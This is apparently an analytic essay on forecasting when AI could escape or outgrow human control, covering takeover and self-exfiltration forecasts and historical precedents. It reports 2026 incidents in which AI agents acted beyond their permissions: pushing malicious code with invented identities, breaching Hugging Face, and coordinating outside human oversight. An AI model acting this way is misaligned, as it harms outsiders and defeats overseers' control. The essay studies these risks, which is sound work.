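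In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything. AISI thought it unnecessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone, so it didn't. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going outside the test's limits. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

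It is unclear whether the agent thought its targets were real. The same uncertainty applies to four incidents that Anthropic reported, all during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks what it believes is a simulated company is doing what it was asked to do, so these cases are stronger evidence of careless testing than of an inclination to act without permission. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

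Newer models don't seem to be better behaved. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The objection that test settings are contrived applies here, but it applies equally to the earlier models. AISI had also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

### Warning levels

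In February 2026, before any of these incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed tracking loss of control the way intelligence agencies track military threats. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would signal trouble (indicators), then look for documented cases (indications). The institute chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The indications found so far determine a warning level.

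| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
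| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it showed three indicators and caused measurable harm to a company that had nothing to do with the test, which suggests level 4. The agents acquired resources without authorisation, coordinated with each other outside human control, which the institute counts as manipulation, and pursued a goal that training had probably instilled by mistake. The scale is based on the assumption that serious behaviour will appear first in mild forms and in ordinary use, but AI companies run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards.

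The scale has no dates, so it can't produce a timeline by itself, but it helps identify what would count as a real change. In every 2026 case, people regained control once they knew what was happening, so nothing came close to level 5. The weak point was slow detection. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, instead of eight days after. It made that estimate in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, and a future incident may look different.

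## Forecasts of when AI could escape or outgrow human control

People regained control in every incident of 2026, so forecasters have no past cases of lasting loss of control to extrapolate from. They have to estimate what an AI would need to be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and whether it would try. Their dates range from 2027 to the 2070s, partly because some forecasters have in mind an AI that copies itself out of a data centre, while others have in mind a world that no longer needs human workers.

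### The hacking threshold in *AI 2027*

The most exact date comes from Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario about how well AI companies could contain their own systems. *Security Forecast* measures an AI's hacking skill by its "hacking horizon". An AI with a horizon of 10 hours can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five top professionals 10 hours. In January 2025, ten participants in a session on AI security estimated the horizon an AI would need to break out of the data centre it runs in. Their estimates came to 271 days for taking control of its own servers and 303 days for copying itself out. Dean rounded both to about a year, or 3,000 working hours. In the scenario, the leading American company's AI reaches this horizon around October 2027 and its Chinese rival's around December.

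The forecast distinguishes three outcomes. In partial subversion, an AI runs unmonitored work on the company's computers, and people can't regain control without shutting the machines down entirely. In full subversion, it also controls the off switches, so people would have to intervene physically. In self-exfiltration, it copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The table gives the chance that the American company's best model would succeed at each.

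| Outcome | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

These are the chances that the AI would succeed if it tried to escape. An AI that crosses the threshold could still fail, because Dean expects security to improve quickly in 2027. Based on hacking skill alone, the Chinese company's AI would have about a 50% chance of copying itself out in December, but Dean lowered this to 10% to account for extreme security.

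The October date depends much more on the scenario than on the ten people's answers. The scenario has the hacking horizon growing from 400 hours in August to 200,000 in December, about nine doublings in four months. At that pace, a threshold ten times higher would delay the crossing by only six weeks or so. At an ordinary pace the date would be quite different. Going from the 5 hours that Dean projected for December 2026 to 3,000 takes

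$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{3000}{5}\right) \approx 9.2 \text{ doublings,}$$

which would take until autumn 2029 at the 3.6 months per doubling that METR found for software tasks. The forecast follows the "racing" version of the story, in which AI makes research a thousand times as fast by the end of 2027.

There is also a reason to think 3,000 hours is too high. The ten participants had in mind a data centre that can withstand the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. Dean expected the top American company to be a level below that at the end of 2026, able to resist criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An AI would presumably need less skill to break out of a less secure data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated, at a time when no public model could reliably do a few days' worth of software work.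 They didn't copy themselves out, so this wasn't self-exfiltration, but it suggests an AI could cause trouble outside its developer's network long before it reached the 3,000-hour threshold.

### Christiano's forecast for the next year

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in a podcast interview published on 16 November that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave his forecast as a private citizen.

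Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports on a lecture the board member gave in Toronto the week before. His example of a takeover was AI that has overpowered governments and makes the decisions in areas that people used to control, which goes far beyond a model on a stolen server. He called the risk of this within three years "high" and the risk within 6 to 18 months "material". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risks" within 6 to 12 months.

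EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. This report is second-hand, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives the 50% without a time limit. The three-year figure is at least compatible with what Christiano said on the podcast, since a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, which is "significantly more" than 10%.

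His argument begins with the automation of AI research. By his reckoning, AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than had been made in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention. If an intelligence explosion followed, he thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point during it. In his view, no current method of alignment (getting an AI to want what its developers intend) has a better than even chance of working on a superintelligence. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to detect in time that something has gone wrong.

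In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises how an AI takeover might happen. In this scenario, a swarm of agents inside an AI company, far more capable than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, followed by the US government.

The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from helping a field to leading it within months. It is weaker evidence about how fast machine learning would go, because an AI can check a proof with little compute, while every machine learning experiment uses more. The step from controlling a company to overthrowing a government has the least evidence behind it. Christiano's 10% presumably allows for doubts like these, but it is an overall judgement that doesn't show the probability he gives each step. The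 10% also allows for a slowdown, while his one in three assumes there isn't one, so dividing the first by the second wouldn't show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is.

He proposes that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he expects this to take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He argues that better security now would make it possible to stop later. Without it, if the companies race ahead and try to stop only when their models are visibly going wrong, a foreign rival could steal the models or methods and carry on.

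Six to 12 months may be optimistic. Dean reports that 21 of 27 respondents at a November 2024 security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier model before 2030. Fifteen of them doubted that the government could bring a whole AI project up to the highest level of security in under six months, even with top priority and more than $100 billion. Christiano admits that few people share his view of a pause. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it.

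### Deadlines that come before a takeover

Some forecasters try to date the last chance to prevent an AI takeover, which may come long before the takeover itself. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody intervenes. He thinks that in a substantial share of the scenarios in which the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months of his post. That deadline falls between May and November 2027, some months before his median for superintelligence.

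Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes two transitions. In an interview quoted by Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he defines the "loss-of-control transition" as the point at which an AI is capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever they are, even if people don't share them. An earlier transition is much harder to see. It happens when

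$$T_{\text{loss}} < T_{\text{solve}},$$

where $T_{\text{loss}}$ is the time left until AI reaches that level and $T_{\text{solve}}$ is the time needed to work out how to control it. Russell says that most of the people he talks to believe this has already happened.

The headline and some of Gardels' own text go further, suggesting that humans have already lost control of AI. Russell's quoted words support only the claim that the earlier transition has happened, and he attributes even that to other people. Because the earlier transition is a comparison between two forecasts, it could be reversed by a pause, which would lengthen $T_{\text{loss}}$, or by a breakthrough in alignment, which would shorten $T_{\text{solve}}$. Russell thinks people might coexist with such systems indefinitely if they learn to build in safety from the start.

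Mowshowitz is more cautious about dates than Christiano or Jurkovic. He wrote on 18 November that humanity could pass the point of no return, or lose control of the future in practice, during 2027, and called this "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". He gives no probability for it, but "unlikely" seems consistent with his estimate of a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, since losing control requires more than such a researcher. He expects the loss of control to be more gradual than a single event, but still finds it useful to speak of a point. He says that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes more time.

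In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They also disagreed about how such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice, so someone could accept Kokotajlo's forecast and still think a takeover improbable.

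### What AI still needs people for

An AI that had taken over would still depend on people to run the power stations. Forecasts of self-sufficiency, the point at which AIs could keep running and growing without any human labour, are therefore mostly later than forecasts of takeover. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from January, Cotra (2026) thought a self-sufficient AI population possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In a debate published by Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years for self-sufficiency, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of it never happening.

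Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Planned Obsolescence notes that AIs could multiply for a while without new chips by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on existing chips. But repairing the grid and making chips require moving physical objects, so the dispute between Cotra and Lee is largely about robots.

Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains. Lee has doubts about the bodies because no robot's hand has the touch sensors and fine control of a human one, and no robot lasts nearly as long between repairs as a person does. He has also seen physical technology arrive late. Delivery robots that he saw working well on a university campus six years ago still aren't everywhere.

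Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The trend is unreliable because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If robots became good enough at manual work by the end of 2027 to set off a huge surge in demand, they think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures allow for the time needed to build factories, which is 6 to 9 months in China and often more than two years in the West. They also allow for the limited supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, which would currently cap world output at about 500,000 humanoids a year.

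Whether that is enough depends on Lee's point about repairs. If factories make $R$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years, the number in working order levels off at

$$N = R \times L.$$

At 5 million a year, robots that last five years would add up to a workforce of 25 million, while robots that last only a week would never number more than 100,000. Building 25 million robots would take five years at that rate, so even the plausible path reaches tens of millions of durable robots only around the middle of the 2030s, close to Cotra's date. They could arrive sooner, since Denain and Rivière leave out robots building more robots and assume that ordinary people manage the expansion.

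Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that AIs ten years from now should be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her reply seems right about chip factories, which are highly profitable, but less convincing about the many smaller suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, she relies on robots becoming general enough to do most physical work, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

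Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. Those people would be scattered around the world, at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole, and their cheap labour would reduce the incentive to automate the remaining work. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might avoid the need for robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

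AI could take over while it still needs people, so the robot forecasts are much less useful for judging how soon a takeover could happen than how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra argues that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers could be enough. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from an earpiece. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Christiano's scenario partly answers Lee's objection, because an AI that controlled a government would also control many of the usual means of getting people to work.

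In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) describes "AI production supremacy", a milestone beyond self-sufficiency at which human workers would only get in the way of making chips, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. Cotra argues that every country would by then depend on a fully automated military, and that AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to.

### Forecasts for 2100 and the next thousand years

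Before 2025, studies of this risk usually covered the period to the end of the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 and published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the gap hardly closed. Extinction is a much narrower outcome than loss of control, so neither number can be used as a forecast of takeover.

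In a study published in 2024, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the subject for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40% and 30%.

The question about a thousand years covered a wider set of bad outcomes, which must explain some of the convergence but can hardly explain most of it. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would have fallen before 2100, more than 20 times what they gave for catastrophe by then. They evidently expected most of the danger to come later. People with that view mainly doubt that dangerous AI is close, and they aren't confident that AI will stay under control for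 good. The faster progress of 2026 should therefore change their forecasts more than those of someone who thinks control is easy.

### Why sceptics expect people to stay in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that control of AI isn't especially hard to keep. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but didn't become anything like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to have large effects but deny that it will escape human control.

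One of their reasons is that after a method is invented, someone has to build products with it, and then organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, since regulators and managers want evidence that a system works before they rely on it. On this view, a more capable model in 2027 wouldn't be running hospitals or armies in 2028.

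Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, meaning the capacity to change the world. People are powerful because of their tools, institutions and legal rights, and an AI has only the access that people give it or that it manages to take. They think a company would be foolish to hand important decisions to a system that hadn't proved itself on smaller ones. People can control an AI without understanding everything it thinks, by restricting its permissions, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-outs, as engineers already do with other systems too complex or too fast for anyone to follow. Defenders can also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of human work.

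The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to return to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which looks for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Some evidence favours a more practical reading. For example, a model attacked far less often when OpenAI gave it ChatGPT's standard setup. Better isolation, or an alarm that reached the right people in May, might have prevented the July attack without anyone solving alignment.

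The attack also weakens part of their case, because the agents took access that nobody had given them and their operator had removed safeguards on purpose. Slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection against Christiano's scenario, which begins inside an AI company, because AI companies adopt their own models at once. Cotra doubts that habit or regulation would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI can do the work.

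The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after AIs compromise a company. To compromise a government as well, AIs would have to overcome people who had noticed, who could cut off power and networks, and who would have AI of their own. This is a good reason to think takeover in 2027 is much less likely than superintelligence in 2027. It is a weaker reason to doubt takeover in the 2030s, because companies and governments may by then have given AI the access it now lacks.

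### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI attacked anyone. States and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company that needs workers has to pay them. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and most taxes come from its owners, that pressure weakens. Each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible by itself, and anyone who refuses may lose out to a competitor who doesn't. People might still vote and hold shares but have less and less effect on what happens.

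Slow diffusion is a reason to worry less about a sudden takeover, but it only slows this process down. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would help as long as people kept insisting on them, but competition would put those who did at a disadvantage.

A sudden takeover would have an approximate date, but a forecaster can date gradual disempowerment only by choosing a measure and a threshold, such as wages falling below a tenth of national income. A different threshold could move the date by decades. Cotra's count of how many people the AIs still need would be a useful measure because it tracks people's remaining bargaining power. She guesses it is now in the tens of millions, but nobody has yet done the detailed mapping of mines, factories and power stations that she wants in order to see how fast it is falling.

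Giving AI control gradually could also raise the chance of a sudden takeover, even if AI progress had slowed. A country that had spent twenty years handing its factories, grid and army to AI would be far easier to take over than one that hadn't.

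## Whether past transfers of power are a guide

No AI takeover has happened, so forecasters can turn to reference-class forecasting. They take past events that resemble a takeover in some way, such as rising states overtaking leading ones or palace guards deposing their rulers, and use the frequency of an outcome among them as its probability next time. Similarly, a builder estimating when a new bridge will be finished can add up the planned time for each stage or look up how late the last fifty bridges were. Past delays are usually the better guide, because plans leave out problems nobody expected.

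One event belongs to many classes with different rates, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. A forty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates. An insurer with enough records can look up the death rate for people in all three. A class that narrow for superintelligence would contain no past cases, so forecasters have to use a wider one, and their choice largely determines the forecast.

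### Rising states and leading states

Political scientists have studied one possible reference class, shifts in power between states, for decades. In 1958 A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one, and that the two then fight over who sets the rules of the international order. An older tradition held nearly the opposite, that a balance of power keeps the peace.

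Graham Allison of Harvard popularized a version of the idea as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, which Allison's team defines as fighting that kills at least 1,000 people a year.

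A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in $s$ of $n$ past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule adds one imagined case of each outcome to the record, so a short run of cases does not produce certainty. For Allison's record, it gives $13/18$, or 72%.

That is the chance of war when a rising state threatens a ruling one. Using it as the chance of an AI takeover, given superintelligence, means assuming that a superintelligence resembles a rising state and that a war resembles a takeover. The second assumption fails even for Allison's own cases. By a rough reading, the rising power came out ahead in only six of the 12 wars (the Habsburgs, the Ottomans, Sweden, eighteenth-century Britain, Prussia, and Japan in 1905). The rising powers that didn't were seventeenth-century England,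 Napoleonic France, tsarist Russia, Germany (twice), and Japan in 1941. None of the ruling powers permanently lost its independence as a result, which would be the closest thing to people losing control for good.

The list of cases is also disputed. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the usual worries about a biased sample don't arise because the team sought "the entire universe of cases". But the project's website lists 14 further candidates, and Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, points out that only seven of those ended in war. Among transitions since the mid-twentieth century, he counts one war in seven. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, adds nine peaceful cases that Allison left out. Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has since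 overtaken all five of those countries' economies.

| Cases | Outcome counted | How often | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's 16 | War | 12 of 16 | 72% |
| Allison's 16 and the 14 further candidates | War | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Allison's 16 and Chan's nine pairs | War | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| Transitions since about 1950 | War | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Allison's 16 | War that the rising power won | 6 of 16 | 39% |
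| Allison's 16 | Ruling power permanently lost its independence | 0 of 16 | 6% |

So forecasters can reach estimates anywhere from 6% to 72% using nearly the same history. Allison agrees that 16 cases are too few for statistical analysis, but he has also written that, judging by the record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not.

The theory behind the numbers also has problems. Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler tested it in 1980 on four wars, checking whether a power transition had taken place around each. Chan objects that starting from wars can't show how often transitions happen without one. Organski and Kugler also treated the United States as outside the central system of great powers as late as 1938, which excluded from their test the peaceful handover from Britain to America, the only change at the top since 1815. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost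 in transition*, found that power transitions are rare and mostly peaceful, and that they more often result from wars than cause them. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that alliances are the more direct cause of war, because they draw states into other states' conflicts.

Hanania objects that Allison picked pairs of states that were already rivals, then checked how often they fought. Hanania compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar and using their record to predict whether two strong strangers will fight. A reference class built the same way for AI would contain only systems that already had the goal of displacing people. Its rate would not help predict whether training will produce such a system, which is the question forecasters most disagree about.

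The 22% figure for recent decades isn't clearly a better guide to AI either. Many scholars credit nuclear weapons for the long peace between great powers, since each side could destroy the other. No one knows whether anything similar would restrain an AI.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

Kokotajlo has long preferred a different set of precedents. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, offers the three men as counterexamples to the argument that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. On this view, the AI would have to start out very powerful or grow much faster than its rivals. Some forecasters had argued roughly this, including, by his account, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano.

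Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized enough ports to give Portugal a hold on Indian Ocean trade. All three had far fewer resources than the societies they attacked. Cortés and Pizarro began with friendly meetings and then took the ruler hostage, which Kokotajlo sees as a precedent for an AI that cooperates until it no longer has to.

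The obvious objection is that smallpox explains much of the Spanish success. An epidemic killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population during the war, and another may have killed the previous Inca emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. That's true, but Afonso took ports and did not conquer the great Asian empires. His conquests were much smaller than the Spanish ones, which is roughly what one would expect if disease mattered a great deal.

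It is less clear how much the weapons mattered. *predictions questions about conquistadors* is a list of guesses its author wrote before reading the histories. It ranks steel armour first among the Spaniards' technologies and guns last, with 20% confidence in the exact order. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading history books taught him a lot but didn't change his overall opinion.

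Local allies complicate the story more than disease does. By Kokotajlo's figure, 98% of Cortés's army was native, so it would be almost as accurate to say that the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects overthrew them with Spanish help. This hardly matters to Kokotajlo's argument, because the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies too, and an AI could likewise play human factions against each other. But it does mean that defenders should watch for divisions among humans. The Aztec empire was vulnerable because so many of its neighbours hated it, and a small outside force would presumably do worse against a society without such divisions.

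The class also contains only successes, because Kokotajlo picked expeditions that worked. With three successes in three attempts, Laplace's rule gives $4/5$, or 80%. But Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico City. Hernando de Soto's expedition through the American South left no colony, and Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Adding just these three failures lowers the estimate to 50%, and a historian could easily find more. The conquistadors refute the claim that a takeover requires more power than everyone else combined, but they are very weak evidence of how often a weaker force succeeds. Kokotajlo also wrote that they prove nothing about AI.

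### Guards, generals and trading companies

Agents who turned on their employers may be a closer match for AI than Cortés is. People are doing something like recruiting AI, training it and giving it power, which the Aztecs didn't do with Cortés. The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors but murdered several of them, and in AD 193 it auctioned off the throne. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys and raised them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because men without local families seemed likely to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years.

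Coups are the one part of this class with decent statistics. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted about 450 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which roughly half succeeded. So the chance of success is about 50%, given an attempt. But there were around 9,000 country-years in that period (one country for one year), so in a typical country and year the chance of a successful coup was about 2.5%. If every country ran that risk independently each year, the chance over 20 years would be

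$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%.$$

A few unstable countries had repeated coups, and many had none. Deciding which group an AI company resembles raises the reference-class problem again.

Loyal guards are also easy to overlook. The Pope's Swiss Guard has served since 1506 without deposing a pope, and most of its men died defending Clement VII when an imperial army sacked Rome in 1527. Historians write about the Praetorians because they rebelled, so a list of famous cases will make guards look more treacherous than they are.

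Chartered companies show a slower way of losing control. The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade, and by 1800 it had an army and was taxing Bengal. Letters between London and Calcutta could take half a year each way, so its officers started wars that their directors heard about much later. Yet the company never displaced the British state, which tightened its supervision from 1773 and took over the company's territories in 1858. The company took control from the Indians it conquered, who had never been its employers. This precedent is closer to an AI that obeys the company that made it but overruns everyone else than to an AI that turns on its makers.

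Coups by guards and generals are an imperfect guide to AI because their rate partly reflects a human desire for money and power, which AI may or may not share. The guards and generals had that desire before anyone hired them, while an AI's aims come mostly from its training.

### Humans and other species

The most worrying class of precedents has only one case, the rise of humans over other species. People dominate the planet because of their intelligence and ability to work together, not their strength, and gorillas' survival now depends far more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. According to what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the second species argument, if people build something that exceeds them as they exceed gorillas, they should expect to end up in the gorillas' position.

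Laplace's rule applied to one case out of one gives $2/3$, or 67%, which is close to the 72% from Allison's 16 cases but rests on far less evidence. Under the rule's assumptions, the uncertainty around the 72% has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard deviation around the 67% is about 24 points, so the true rate could be almost anything.

Critics of the argument can point out that gorillas didn't select early humans for kindness to gorillas, test them, or keep a way to switch them off. People did some of this when they bred dogs from wolves, and dogs haven't taken power from humans. But dogs are less intelligent than people, so their example doesn't show whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

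The species comparison explains why a large gap in ability could matter even without hatred. People have wiped out many animals by farming the land they lived on, with no particular wish to harm them. But the comparison adds little evidence about how likely AI is to take power, beyond the general claim that more capable agents tend to get their way. It also doesn't help predict when that might happen, because humans were rare for most of their history, and their intelligence gave them control of the planet only after hundreds of thousands of years.

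### How AI differs from all of them

People build and train AI, which should make a takeover less likely than any of the classes except the guards would suggest. Developers can put an AI through ten thousand staged temptations, read a partial record of its thoughts, and then retrain it, which no sultan could do with a Mamluk. The benefit depends on the training working, and it hadn't fully worked for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers also give AI access that foreign conquerors lacked. Cortés had to sail to Mexico and talk his way into the capital, while AI agents already write the code that runs their developers' computers. For AI of roughly human ability, I expect the added control to lower the risk, relative to foreign conquerors, by more than the added access raises it. I'm much less sure about a superintelligence that could tell a staged temptation from a real one.

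The ability to copy AI, by contrast, makes the historical rates look too low on balance. Pizarro couldn't turn one good officer into a thousand, and most states need twenty years to raise a soldier. Copies may also find it easier to act together. A colonel planning a coup has to guess which other officers will join, and many coups never start because nobody wants to be the first to ask. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same invitation in the same way, as most of the agents on OpenAI's message board did in July. This similarity also helps defenders somewhat, since a weakness they find in one copy probably exists in all the others.

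Speed also sets AI apart from past rising powers. A ruling state usually has decades to notice a rising one, form alliances and rearm, and even the Aztecs had two years. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew. A fast opponent also leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes, and most of Allison's ruling powers survived by recovering from theirs. Speed matters less for anything that involves building factories or moving troops, because physical work limits how fast an AI can act, just as it limits people.

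Finally, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Early humans never needed gorillas to keep them alive, so an early AI takeover is less likely than the species comparison implies. The other comparisons are less affected, because Cortés relied on his allies for food as well as soldiers, and the Mamluks relied on others to grow their wheat. Both still ruled, though their dependence gave them a strong reason to keep their subjects alive.

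These adjustments don't fully cancel out, and nobody has a principled way to quantify them. I think they favour people while AI is about as capable as experts and still needs human labour, and favour AI once it is well beyond that point. A single historical rate for "takeover given superintelligence" would hide this change, which is a reason to give it little weight in any joint estimate.

### Dates from the record of past research

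All of the classes so far concern what happens once a powerful newcomer exists. Forecasters use quite different classes to estimate when one will arrive.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks when someone should expect AGI if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since heard only how much work went into the field and that AGI hasn't arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

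Laplace's rule gives a quick answer. Treating each year as an attempt, 65 failures by the end of 2020 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have told the founders of the field to expect a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Hardly any technology is that easy, so Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, $1/X$, which he draws from other reference classes. With his preferred settings, after $n$ years of failure the chance of success in the next $m$ years is

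$$\frac{m}{X + n + m - 1}.$$

Setting $X = 2$ recovers Laplace's answer. He took other values from four classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than one expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 |
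| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed open | About 1/170 |

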